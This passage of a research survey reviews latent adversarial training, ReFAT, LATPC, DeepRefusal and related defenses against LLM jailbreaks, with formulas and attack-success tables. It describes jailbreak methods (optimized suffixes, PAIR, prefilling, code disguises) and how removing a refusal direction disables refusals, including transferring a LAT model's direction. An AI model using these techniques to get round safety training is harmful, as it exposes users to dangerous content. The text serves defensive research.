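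With the password, however, accuracy stayed within 0.04 of the original model's, so the ability was still there. The researchers also report that removing the rerouting adapter restored the earlier behavior, but this is weaker evidence because the adapter holds all the changes that rerouting made. They conclude that rerouting blocks access to an ability without erasing it. They also found that rerouting disrupts extended writing much more than choosing a single letter on a multiple-choice test, so such a test can be a misleading measure of what a rerouted model will reveal. They studied models that hid an ability behind a password, not models under a jailbreak, but the distinction between blocking and erasing applies to harmful answers too. A rerouted model may still contain the harmful information, and the defense then depends on access staying blocked.

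## Latent adversarial training: searching for harmful perturbations of hidden states

Latent adversarial training (LAT) also acts on hidden states but, unlike representation rerouting, first searches for a small change to the activations that makes a harmful answer likely. It then trains the model to refuse despite that change. Developers can use LAT without collecting jailbreaks or knowing how any jailbreak works.

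### One round of search and training

Split the network at some layer. Let f(x) be the activations that the layers up to that point compute from a request x, and let g be the rest of the network, so that the model's output is g(f(x)). Ordinary adversarial training adds a perturbation δ to the input, whereas LAT adds it to f(x). Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the objective as

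min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L( g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

The notation follows Mądry and colleagues' min–max formula. Here yᵢ is the answer the model should give, and ε is the maximum length of the perturbation. This version is untargeted because the search looks for a perturbation that makes the right answer unlikely, regardless of what the model writes instead.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, applied a targeted version to jailbreaks. Their search aims for a particular harmful answer ỹᵢ:

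min over δᵢ of L( g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), ỹᵢ ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Training then makes the refusal yᵢ more likely under whatever δᵢ the search has found.

The search uses projected gradient descent. The gradient gives the effect of each coordinate of δ on the loss, so the algorithm takes a small step in the direction that most helps the attack, then scales δ back to length ε if it has grown longer than that. For example, if ε is 2.5 and a step takes δ to (3, 4), which has length 5, the algorithm halves it to (1.5, 2). *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a later implementation that takes 16 steps per search.

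Sheshadri and colleagues use both answers in both halves of the round. If P gives probabilities from the perturbed model, then

search loss = −log P(ỹ) − log(1 − P(y))

training loss = −log P(y) − log(1 − P(ỹ))

These are the "toward" and "away" terms from R2D2, except that the search swaps the two answers. Suppose that, without a perturbation, a model gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 and the harmful answer 0.05. (Real answers are many tokens long and far less probable.) The search loss is 5.30. A perturbation that changes the probabilities to 0.3 and 0.6 lowers the search loss to 0.87 and raises the training loss from 0.16 to 2.12. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the training loss with the perturbation still in place. A further loss on ordinary conversations, without any perturbation, keeps the model useful.

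Sheshadri and colleagues perturb four layers at once, with a separate limit on the perturbation at each layer, because this usually worked better than perturbing one. They perturb activations only at the request's tokens because the search for perturbations and the training use different answers.

### From image classifiers to language models

The method began in image recognition. In *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2017) perturbed the intermediate activations of image classifiers, mainly to make them more accurate on new images. They reused gradients from the previous batch of images, so the perturbations required almost no extra computation during training.

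Kumari, Singh and colleagues introduced the name "latent adversarial training" (LAT) two years later in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019). They found that classifiers trained to withstand attacks on their inputs were still easy to disrupt in their hidden layers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, a short period of LAT brought accuracy under attack to 53.8%. The same amount of further ordinary adversarial training gave 47.1%, and random noise in the hidden layer gave 47.0%, so the improvement came from searching for harmful perturbations.

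Alignment researchers arrived at a similar idea because they were worried about deception. A model might behave well in training and badly in deployment, and a search over inputs might never reveal this. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) gives the example of a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a huge number that nobody had factored. An adversary would have to factor the number to trigger the misbehavior during training. Hubinger therefore explored a proposal by Paul Christiano in which the adversary only has to describe a situation where the model would misbehave.

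Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, proposed an adversary called the Surgeon that edits the activations of the model in training. The Surgeon can trigger bad behavior directly, without finding the input that would normally trigger it. Jermyn also explained why the edits need a limit. If the aim is to stop a model from ever writing a certain word, an unrestricted Surgeon can always force the word by pushing the last layer toward it, and the model learns nothing useful from the training.

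Casper and colleagues cite the vision research and thank Christiano, Hubinger and Jermyn for their posts. They tested untargeted LAT on an image classifier, a text classifier and Llama 2 7B Chat. They compared it with random perturbations of the same size and with ordinary adversarial training. For text, ordinary adversarial training perturbed the vectors that represent the input tokens.

LAT improved the trade-off between normal accuracy and accuracy under 18 kinds of attack absent from training. On images, its improvement was 68% greater than that of adversarial training on the pixels. On the text classifier, its improvement was 1.1% greater than that of the corresponding method. The results for Llama 2 were mixed. In one experiment, LAT was better than perturbing the input vectors at making the model forget harmful text but worse at removing backdoors, hidden triggers that the researchers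 had planted. Every method, including LAT, strengthened the backdoors at some settings. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks and suggested targeted LAT as future work.

### Results against jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues, again including Casper, took up that suggestion a few months later. They generated harmful requests with Mistral 7B, harmful answers with Zephyr 7B, which was tuned to be helpful, and refusals with Llama 2 7B Chat. Their baseline, refusal training, used the same pairs of answers without perturbations. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B. StrongREJECT, a judge based on GPT-4o, scored the attack success rates.

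| Test on Llama 3 8B | Original | Refusal training | With perturbations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Optimized suffix (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Rewriting by an attacker model (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus a suffix | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

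Refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement against prefilling and suffix attacks. But PAIR succeeded more often after refusal training, and less often only once the perturbations were added. Adding them also lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points, whereas refusal training alone had left it unchanged.

The last column also overstates what LAT contributes, because those runs perturbed the input vectors as well as the hidden states. Perturbing the input vectors alone is a separate defense called embedding-space adversarial training. It is the same procedure with the split placed before the first layer, and Sheshadri and colleagues took it from work by another group at about the same time. They did not report its separate effect for Llama 3, but they did for Llama 2 7B Chat, where refusal training with perturbed input vectors cut the success rate of prefilling from 27.7% to 4.3%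 and that of suffixes from 16.8% to 1.9%. Perturbing deeper layers as well could therefore remove at most another 4.3 and 1.9 percentage points on these attacks, though Sheshadri and colleagues report that the combination was the most robust on average.

The reduction in computation is much larger. R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many passes through Llama 2 as plain refusal training. The combined method needed only nine times as many, over 700 times fewer than R2D2, and did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure. It also used about 36 times fewer hours of processor time. But embedding-space adversarial training also needed only nine times as many passes as refusal training, so the reduction comes from searching over vectors instead of words, regardless of the vectors' layer.

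Targeting a specific harmful answer made LAT more effective on Llama 3. Untargeted LAT was about as good as targeted LAT or slightly worse against most attacks, but much worse against prefilling and suffix attacks. One likely reason is that an untargeted search can succeed by making the model write nonsense, and training the model to recover from nonsense does little to prepare it for resisting a jailbreak. However, untargeted LAT did less damage to general ability.

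The absolute success rates depend heavily on the judge. Sheshadri and colleagues read the answers themselves and estimated that, in some cases, most of those StrongREJECT had marked as harmful might not be. HarmBench's judge gave even higher success rates, such as 72.9% instead of 48.8% for prefilling on the original Llama 3, though the methods compared similarly under both judges. The researchers also attacked their Llama 3 model by hand and found it fairly hard to jailbreak, but presenting a request as a question about history still worked. This resembles the past-tense rewording that Park and colleagues studied.

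### What interpretability contributed

Both LAT papers start from the claim that fine-tuning tends to hide a model's abilities without removing them. They cite a mechanistic study by Jain and colleagues, who compared fine-tuning to changing a "wrapper" around a stable set of abilities. If harmful abilities remain inside the model, an attack on its hidden states may reach them more easily than an attack through its input, and training against hidden-state attacks may remove those abilities more thoroughly.

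Interpretability research supplied part of the evidence for this claim, along with research on fine-tuning and on how models forget. LAT is adversarial training that borrows a general idea about hidden states, not an account of any specific jailbreak. Neither LAT formula contains a refusal direction, attention head or token that someone had found to matter. Gradient search finds the perturbation, and the researchers chose the layers by trying several. Sheshadri and colleagues leave the mechanisms behind harmful behavior to future work, and suggest that interpretability might help to design better perturbations.

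It is also unclear whether LAT removes harmful abilities, as its developers hoped. Their most direct evidence comes from unlearning experiments, in which they added LAT to RMU and to another method for removing hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security from Zephyr 7B. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training repeatedly on the same two examples. This closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models without LAT, and 59.9% with it. LAT made the knowledge harder to recover, but two examples could hardly have taught the model so much from scratch, so a good deal of the knowledge must have survived. Sheshadri and colleagues say that their results "support but do not yet confirm" the idea that LAT removes the circuitry responsible.

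### How LAT changes the refusal direction

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) was the first close study of refusal inside a LAT-trained model, and appeared a year after the method. It compared three versions of Llama 2 7B Chat: the original, one with embedding-space adversarial training, and one with untargeted LAT at layer 4. The training followed the recipe of Casper and colleagues, so the findings may not hold for targeted LAT.

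They paired 100 harmful requests with harmless ones and subtracted one activation from the other in each pair, at the last token in layer 14. They then used singular value decomposition to find the perpendicular directions that account for the most variation in these differences. In the original model, the first direction accounted for 49% of the variation and the second for 5%. The figures were similar after embedding-space training, at 44% and 5%. After LAT they were 54% and 20%, so the first two directions together accounted for about three-quarters of the variation.

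Abbas and colleagues had expected the opposite, that perturbing the hidden states would spread refusal over more directions and make it harder to remove. To test this, they computed a refusal direction for each model, as Arditi and colleagues had, and ablated it at every layer and token. They also tried ablating one model's direction in another. The table shows how many of 520 harmful requests each model still refused, with 95% confidence intervals.

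| Model under attack | Its own direction removed | Original model's direction removed | LAT model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% (16.9–23.9) | same as its own | 10.8% (8.1–13.4) |
| Embedding-space training | 38.1% (33.9–42.3) | 24.0% (20.4–27.7) | 13.7% (10.7–16.6) |
| LAT | 16.9% (13.7–20.1) | 25.8% (22.0–29.5) | same as its own |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT makes a model more vulnerable to the removal of its own direction. The LAT model is much more vulnerable than the embedding-space-trained model, but its interval overlaps with the original model's. Their claim that LAT improves resistance to directions from other models is also weakly supported, because the LAT model's 25.8% is close to the results for both the original model and the embedding-space-trained model.

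The result is clearer for the LAT model's refusal direction. Removing it from the original model left about half as many refusals as removing the original's own direction. It also reduced refusals more than the alternative directions did when removed from the model with embedding-space training. Someone with access to a model's weights could therefore apply LAT to a copy, extract the direction, and use it to disable refusals in the original more thoroughly. Because this attack requires access to the weights, it is little evidence of whether LAT helps against prompts.

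The measurements only loosely fit the proposed explanation that LAT concentrates refusal so that a single vector captures it better. LAT increased the first direction's share by only 5 percentage points and the second's by about 15, and removing one vector should leave much of a signal spread across two directions in place. The study measured each property separately and did not test whether one causes the other.

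### Wider tests and a more varied search

LAT has since become a standard baseline. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, tested the targeted version on three models against seven attacks, including ones that hide a request inside a programming task. All three models are small and, though newer than Llama 2, not recent. Chen and colleagues argue that targeted LAT trains a model on too narrow a range of failures. Each search aims for a fixed answer that simply complies, whereas real jailbreaks also elicit harmful content as fiction, as code or in other languages.

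Their alternative learns many directions v₁, …, v_K at an early layer without setting a target answer. It measures how each direction shifts the activations at a later layer, averaged over a batch of harmful requests. These average shifts form the columns of a matrix C, and the search maximizes its nuclear norm, ‖C‖*, which is the sum of its singular values. The norm is larger when the shifts are longer and when they point in more different directions. Two shifts of length 1 in the same direction give √2, or about 1.41, while two at right angles give 2. Chen and colleagues report that some of the resulting directions made a model answer in code, in character or in another language, although nobody had specified these styles.

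The table shows the average harmfulness of the answers, on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 100, and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that each model refused.

| Model and training | Optimized suffixes | Code-based disguise | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 49.9 | 23.3 | 5.6% |
| Targeted LAT | 6.9 | 19.9 | 21.5% |
| Target-free LAT | 1.3 | 6.3 | 12.5% |
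| Llama 3 8B, original | 29.8 | 22.3 | 10.0% |
| Targeted LAT | 4.5 | 19.2 | 38.4% |
| Target-free LAT | 2.2 | 8.3 | 19.5% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 63.3 | 25.9 | 1.2% |
| Targeted LAT | 9.7 | 22.8 | 4.7% |
| Target-free LAT | 3.2 | 8.9 | 4.2% |

Targeted LAT again worked well against suffixes but barely reduced the harm from code-based disguises. ReFAT's scores against both were close to targeted LAT's. The failure against code-based disguises is the kind that mismatched generalization would predict, and training on direct requests with perturbed activations did not prevent it.

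Over-refusal also rises much more than the original paper suggests. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their Llama 3 model complied with 99.8% of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written to resemble the harmful ones in style. Chen and colleagues used OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests that come much closer to harmful subjects, and their LAT-trained Llama 3 refused 38.4% of them. The two figures are not directly comparable because Chen and colleagues trained their own version of the model, but the easier test could have missed the problem.

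Chen and colleagues also isolated the effect of the perturbations in a comparison on Qwen. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same refusals fitted the training data fastest but left the model most vulnerable. Adding a single targeted perturbation helped, and adding 64 very different ones helped much more, about as much as using all 512 from the search. This supports their view that variety matters more than number. But the targeted version here used only one direction at a time, while Sheshadri and colleagues search for a separate perturbation for every training example, which may already provide some of that variety.

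Skipping the search reduces computation. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) proposes adding random perturbations to selected hidden layers for just 20 training steps, then blending the resulting weights with the original ones to preserve general ability. In the image classifiers that Kumari and colleagues and Casper and colleagues tested, random perturbations gave less protection than ones found by search. A direct comparison with LAT is therefore needed to show how much protection, if any, this kind of defense loses.

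## Training against removal of the refusal direction

Most of the computation in latent adversarial training goes to searching for a harmful perturbation. Yu and colleagues thought the search was unnecessary because they had studied how jailbreaks change a model's activations and believed they knew which perturbation to use. Their defense, refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT), trains a model to refuse while the refusal direction is removed from its activations. It is the clearest case of an analysis of jailbreaks leading to a defense, since they remove the same direction in training that they had measured in the analysis.

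### What four attacks do to the direction

Arditi and colleagues, who discovered the direction, had seen one optimized suffix suppress it in one small model. Yu and colleagues tested four kinds of attack on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B: GCG suffixes, PAIR, AutoDAN's role-play templates and handwritten jailbreaks. They applied these to 400 harmful requests and kept the attempts that succeeded. At each layer, they computed the average shift that an attack caused at the last token of the user's turn:

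s = mean(requests with the attack) − mean(the same requests without it)

If an attack works by removing the refusal direction r, then s should point roughly along −r. If r = (3, 4), as in the earlier example, and an attack shifts the average by s = (−5, 0), the cosine similarity between s and −r is 15/25 = 0.6. In all three models, the shifts from all four attacks aligned much more closely with −r than with a comparison direction, except in the earliest layers. Yu and colleagues made the comparison direction by splitting the same requests into two random groups.

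They then intervened. While the model processed a successful jailbreak, they reset its activations along the refusal direction to the level typical of the plain requests:

h′ = h − r̂r̂ᵀh + r̄

where r̄ is the average component along r̂ for harmful requests without an attack. This disabled nearly all of the attacks. As with the jailbreak vectors that Ball and colleagues subtracted, though, restoring a refusal need not reverse what the jailbreak did. Yu and colleagues report that scores on MMLU and MT-Bench barely changed, but they label the intervention in that table as removal of the direction, not restoration. Neither the paper nor its appendices include a restoration test with a random direction.

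Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, later ran that control for one model and one attack. They took a version of Gemma 2 9B trained on recovery examples and attacked it with requests in scrambled word order, which worked 82.0% of the time and cut activation along the refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring that activation lowered the success rate to 0%, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80.0%. This suggests that, at least for this attack, the drop came from restoring the refusal direction specifically and not from the disturbance of adding any vector.

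### How close removal comes to the worst case

Yu and colleagues next tested whether removing the refusal direction approximates the worst-case perturbation that adversarial training searches for. They perturbed the model's activations with 100 vectors of length 1, 99 of them random and one the refusal direction from a given layer. They then ranked the vectors by how far each shifted the model from refusing toward complying. Refusal directions from the last few layers ranked near the top, and Yu and colleagues conclude that removing the direction does approximate the worst-case perturbation.

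That conclusion is too strong, because almost any direction that affects refusal would outrank 99 random vectors. Llama 3 8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and in a space that large a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 with any given direction. The natural comparison is with a perturbation found by gradient search, as in LAT, but Yu and colleagues did not include one in the ranking.

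The formulas also leave some doubt about what the ranking measured. The safety score is printed as

z = log p(refusal) / log p(compliance)

Both logarithms are negative. If they are −10 and −50, the model strongly prefers to refuse and z is 0.2. If the values are swapped, the model prefers to comply and z is 5. The printed score therefore rises as the model becomes less safe, although Yu and colleagues treat a low score as the attacker's goal. The formula also adds the refusal direction where one would expect subtraction. The two slips cancel as printed, so a vector that strengthened refusal would pass the test, though the experiment itself may well have been sound.

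### Training without the direction

ReFAT skips the inner search of the min–max formula and uses the refusal direction as the perturbation. With x for a harmful request, y for a refusal, and x′ and y′ for a harmless request and its helpful answer, training minimizes

L = −p E[log f(y | x, H − R)] − (1 − p) E[log f(y | x, H)] − E[log f(y′ | x′, H′)]

Here f gives the model's probabilities, H and H′ are its activations on the two requests, and R is the set of refusal directions, one per layer. The first term rewards refusing with the direction removed, the second rewards refusing normally, and the third keeps the model useful. Yu and colleagues set p to 0.5, so the direction is removed about half the time, and only in the last three-quarters of the layers.

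In the formula and the pseudocode, removal means subtracting the whole difference between the harmful and harmless averages, not projecting the direction out. In the earlier example, the harmful average was (4, 5) and the harmless average was (1, 1), so r = (3, 4). Subtracting r moves an average harmful request onto the harmless average, so the model has to rely on some other sign that the request is harmful.

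The refusal direction shifts as the weights change, so Yu and colleagues recompute it every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues chose their direction by testing how candidates affected refusals, but ReFAT includes no such test during training. After training, the model runs normally, with the direction left in place.

### Results on Llama 3 8B

The training data, 5,000 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones, came mostly from the set that Zou and colleagues had assembled for representation rerouting. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over three judge models. The last column gives the rates for an attack that removes the refusal direction from the model's activations.

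| Llama 3 8B | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Handwritten | Mean of the four | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.1% | 29.9% | 2.1% | 7.1% | 16.6% | 53.3% |
| Refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 1.5% | 7.2% | 16.5% | 50.8% |
| R2D2 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 1.3% | 6.3% | 12.4% | 43.9% |
| Embedding-space training | 11.8% | 16.1% | 0.8% | 8.0% | 9.2% | 36.5% |
| LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 0.1% | 6.3% | 9.0% | 45.0% |
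| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% | 7.8% | 10.4% |

The comparison with refusal training is the most informative because it isolates the effect of removing the direction. On Llama, refusal training did not lower the mean success rate of the four prompt attacks, while ReFAT cut it by more than half. On Mistral, the mean success rate was 41.6% with refusal training and 18.4% with ReFAT, and on Gemma it was 26.5% and 9.2%. On plain harmful requests, however, the ReFAT version of Llama gave harmful answers slightly more often than the refusal-trained version (7.6% compared with 4.9%).

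ReFAT has only a small overall advantage over LAT, which did better against suffixes but worse against PAIR. Yu and colleagues used a LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released, so differences in training data could explain the gap in either direction. They trained the R2D2 and embedding-space models on their own data with the default settings, which they found hard to improve. The largest gap is in the last column, as expected, because ReFAT trains models against that same intervention.

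General ability fell only slightly, from 65.9 to 65.2 on MMLU and from 7.24 to 6.98 on MT-Bench. The model complied with 97.6% of harmless requests that look harmful, about the same as before. However, those requests came from XSTest, a benchmark that also supplied 150 of the training examples, so the model had been trained on very similar requests.

ReFAT's clearest advantage is its cost. By Yu and colleagues' count, a training step takes 2.5 passes through the model on average, forward and backward passes together, compared with 22 for LAT or embedding-space training and 2,572 for R2D2. That makes ReFAT about 9 times cheaper than the first two and about 1,000 times cheaper than R2D2. (The paper's figure of 1,700 matches the forward passes alone.)

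Nobody trained a control with a random direction removed. The best substitute in the table is a comparison with methods that search for a perturbation without using a theory of refusal, which did almost as well against prompt attacks. On this evidence, the analysis of jailbreaks saved a great deal of computation but added little protection beyond what such a search provides.

### Attempts to repeat the result

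Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparisons because it has no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its published results.

In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) ran ReFAT on four models as a baseline for their method, LATPC. The table averages their HarmBench results over five attacks: GCG, PAIR, handwritten jailbreaks, templates mutated by a language model, and templates completed by random search.

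| Average attack success | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.3% | 78.4% | 25.7% | 55.6% |
| Refusal training | 29.3% | 50.8% | 20.1% | 49.4% |
| ReFAT | 22.5% | 57.0% | 14.2% | 52.8% |
| LATPC | 6.3% | 25.1% | 10.3% | 42.4% |

In these runs, ReFAT improved on refusal training for Llama and Gemma but did worse for Mistral and Qwen2. The results differ most from the original paper's on Mistral, where PAIR succeeded against ReFAT 72.3% of the time, compared with the 21.8% that Yu and colleagues measured. A stronger version of PAIR may explain part of the difference, since PAIR also succeeded more often against the undefended model (85.5% instead of 69.7%). Developers of a rival method also have less reason to tune ReFAT carefully. Still, the benefit of removing the direction during training seems to depend on the model and on details that the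 original paper does not specify.

### Masking part of the direction

Yi and colleagues suspected that ReFAT disturbs too much. LATPC pairs harmful requests with harmless ones and measures how much the difference between their activations varies from pair to pair, separately for each coordinate. It keeps the 30% of coordinates that vary least and subtracts only those from a harmful request's activations during training:

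h′ = h − λ (M ⊙ r)

where M is a list of ones and zeros marking the kept coordinates, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and λ is 0.6. Yi and colleagues call the kept coordinates safety-critical because they differ consistently between harmful and harmless requests.

However, low variation is a doubtful sign of importance. Suppose one coordinate differs by 0.1 in each of three pairs, and another differs by 2, 3 and 4. The rule ranks the first coordinate higher, even though it barely separates the two kinds of request. Yi and colleagues did not compare their mask with a random one of the same size.

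LATPC's second part addresses over-refusal while the model runs. At each layer, a linear classifier estimates the probability P that a request is harmless but looks harmful, as opposed to plainly harmless:

P = sigmoid(Wh + b)

If P exceeds a threshold P₀ close to zero, the method moves h along W by just enough to bring P down to P₀. The signed distance is

δ = (sigmoid⁻¹(P₀) − Wh − b) / ‖W‖

With P₀ = 0.01, sigmoid⁻¹(P₀) is about −4.6. If Wh + b is 1.4 and W has length 2, then δ = (−4.6 − 1.4)/2 = −3, so the activation moves 3 units toward the plainly harmless requests.

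This correction cut refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking requests from 83.1% to 45.0% on Mistral and from 48.5% to 33.1% on Gemma. Harmful requests can also trigger it, because the classifier never learned to tell them from requests that only look harmful. With the correction, the success rate of the random-search attack rose from 10.7% to 26.4% on Mistral but fell from 67.9% to 13.8% on Llama. Yi and colleagues do not explain why a step designed to reduce refusals blocked so many attacks on Llama.

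On Llama, the same attack succeeded against ReFAT 88.1% of the time, so most of LATPC's large advantage there came from the correction and not from the masked training. The paper gives two over-refusal rates for the finished Llama model, 26.2% in one table and 36.2% in another. The second is consistent with the before-and-after figures beside it and would put LATPC above ReFAT's 29.2%. Targeted LAT stopped about as many attacks on Llama as LATPC did (6.1% average attack success), but it refused 44.6% of the harmless requests.

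### Fixed directions and multiple directions

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) changes ReFAT in other ways. Its method, DeepRefusal, computes one refusal direction before training and uses it throughout. During training, it selects a random half of the layers and removes the direction from a random half of the tokens in those layers, including tokens in the answer. It also adds recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues, in which the model must refuse after 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer. The paper tests these components separately on Llama 3 8B.

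| Training on Llama 3 8B | GCG | Code-based disguise | Prefilling | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 62.0% | 58.8% | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Recovery examples only | 50.0% | 46.7% | 3.0% | 77.7% |
| Direction removal only | 50.0% | 5.2% | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Both (DeepRefusal) | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| DeepRefusal, recomputing the direction | 14.0% | 7.5% | 76.2% | 75.8% |

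Removing the refusal direction during training and training on harmful openings each protected against the attack they imitate, but not against the other attack. Neither helped much alone against suffixes, but together they stopped nearly all suffix attacks. A suffix may both weaken refusal at the prompt and push the model into a compliant opening, which would explain this result, though the paper does not test that explanation. Against the code-based disguise, removing the direction gave protection that training on harmful openings did not. That protection did not carry over to every model, and on Mistral 7B the disguise still worked against DeepRefusal 73.5% of the time.

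The last row is the closest to ReFAT. According to the paper, a direction recomputed during training was very unstable and often failed to control refusal when added or removed. A model trained on such directions could learn to resist the wrong perturbation, which may be one reason ReFAT is hard to reproduce. The row's 76.2% success rate for prefilling is also hard to explain if this version kept the recovery examples, as the description implies, because those examples alone brought the rate down to 3.0%.

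Removing the direction more often during training also makes the model refuse more harmless requests that look suspicious. It refused 20.0% of them with recovery examples alone, 28.5% with DeepRefusal's usual settings, and 49.5% when training removed the direction everywhere.

Coalson and Hong object that all these methods reinforce one refusal direction, while a model can have several. In their tests on Llama 3 8B, removing the usual averaged direction broke DeepRefusal on 16.0% of requests, but removing one found by gradient search broke it on 37.5%. They use the engineering term fail-open for ordinary refusal, because losing one component is enough to make the model comply. Their method aims to make refusal fail-closed, so that if one component is lost, others still produce the refusal.

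It works in ten rounds. Each round finds a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing, adds it to the list of earlier ones, and trains the model to refuse with all of them missing:

h′ = h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span every direction found so far, so this extends the usual projection to several directions. A second loss keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

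Removing all ten directions from the finished Llama model raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to only 1%. In a version trained by removing only the newest direction in each round, the rate rose to 97%. The model can evidently learn to refuse in ways that don't depend on the removed directions. It is less clear what those ways are, but the last five directions were barely active on harmful requests, and Coalson and Hong suspect that in the later rounds the model learns mechanisms that no single direction can capture.

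Across five models and six attacks, Coalson and Hong's method had an average attack success rate of 1.6%, compared with 3.3% for DeepRefusal, 4.5% for embedding-space training and 11.1% for recovery examples. LAT's blind search again came close, at 2.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Coalson and Hong's models complied with more harmless requests, 88.5% on average against 77.6% for LAT, so their analysis of refusal may have helped mainly by reducing unnecessary refusals. But their Llama 3 8B still gave harmful answers to 83.5–87.5% of requests under prefilling, which the training did not include.

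### Other languages and registers

Yu and colleagues found that some of the suffixes that still worked against their ReFAT version of Llama changed the style of the reply. One made the model comply in Italian, and another made it comply in very casual English. They suggest that the refusal direction came from requests in standard English, so training against its removal protected the model less in other languages and registers. Their remedy is to compute the direction from more varied requests.

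This explanation is plausible but rests on a few examples. Yu and colleagues did not measure how often a change of language or register defeats the defense, or whether the same suffixes would have worked without that change. A direct test would also have to compute the refusal direction in each language and check whether it is still easy to suppress after ReFAT.

DeepRefusal's results are more encouraging, although it too trains against a single direction. The paper tested 440 harmful requests in each of five languages: French, Chinese, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam. On Llama 3 8B, the rate of harmful answers fell from 20–29% to below 1% in every language. On Mistral 7B, it fell from 57.3% to 4.6% in French and from 21.4% to 5.9% in Marathi. DeepRefusal does not train specifically for these languages.

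So refusal learned mostly in English can carry over to translated requests. But these were plain translations without a suffix, and the paper does not show how well ordinary refusal training would have worked on them. The failures that Yu and colleagues found combine an attack with a change in the language of the reply, and a model may handle either one alone better than both. Nobody has run the corresponding test for dialects or casual speech.

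### Coupling harmfulness and refusal

All the methods above assume that a jailbreak acts on refusal. *HARC* (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), a July 2026 paper, instead starts from Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. It aims to train a model so that a jailbreak can't suppress one signal without also suppressing the other.

The researchers first tested three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B: a persona prompt, PAIR, and a prompt that hides the request in code. They measured harmfulness at the last token of the user's text and refusal at the template token after it. In a late layer, the persona prompt suppressed refusal but left harmfulness high. PAIR pushed harmfulness below the level of harmless requests while refusal stayed active. Hiding the request in code suppressed both, so the request looked much like a harmless one.

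PAIR's result complicates the claim by Yu and colleagues that all attacks remove the refusal direction, but the two studies may be measuring different things. Yu and colleagues took their direction at the last token of the user's turn and say it predicts how harmful a request is. If that token belongs to the user's text and not the template, their "refusal feature" is close to what Zhao and colleagues call harmfulness, and PAIR lowers it in both studies. The pattern is also less distinct in Qwen2.5 7B, where the harmfulness and refusal signals stayed moderate to high under both the persona prompt and PAIR.

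The researchers then extended the measurements to the answer. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of the reply and computed two more directions, again by subtracting averages:

v_harm = mean(harmful answers) − mean(harmless answers)

v_refuse = mean(refusals) − mean(harmful answers)

Under the persona prompt and PAIR, the answers looked like other harmful answers, even though PAIR had hidden the harm in the prompt. Under the code disguise, the signals were weaker but still distinguishable from harmless text. This resembles what Lindsey and colleagues saw in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which represented the harm only after it had started to reply. However, the researchers plotted each attack at the token where its signal peaked, which biases the plots toward showing a signal. They also did not intervene on these signals during a jailbreak, so this part of the work is not a mechanistic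 analysis in the sense used here, only a set of measurements.

HARC's training loss for a harmful request is

L = max(0, m − cos(h_text, v_harm)) + max(0, m − cos(h_template, v_refuse))

where h_text and h_template are the activations at the two tokens, the directions are the ones computed at those tokens, and m is 0.5. If the two cosines are 0.4 and −0.1, the loss is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, mostly because refusal is too weak. For harmless requests, the loss penalizes any positive cosine. A matching loss applies to the answer, and two further terms train explicit refusals and keep answers to harmless requests close to the original model's. The method acts on two to four layers and updates the directions every 200 steps.

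This formula raises each of the signals on harmful requests but couples them only indirectly, as the researchers acknowledge. The harmfulness and refusal directions became more similar in the chosen layers after training, which is some evidence that the coupling took place.

The table compares HARC with earlier defenses on four attacks: PAIR, persuasion, nested stories and the code disguise. The harm scores are average ratings from a judge model, rescaled to 0–100. The paper calls them attack success rates, but a score of 25 can mean that every answer was mildly harmful. RepBend is related to representation rerouting, and CAST steers activations toward refusal while the model runs.

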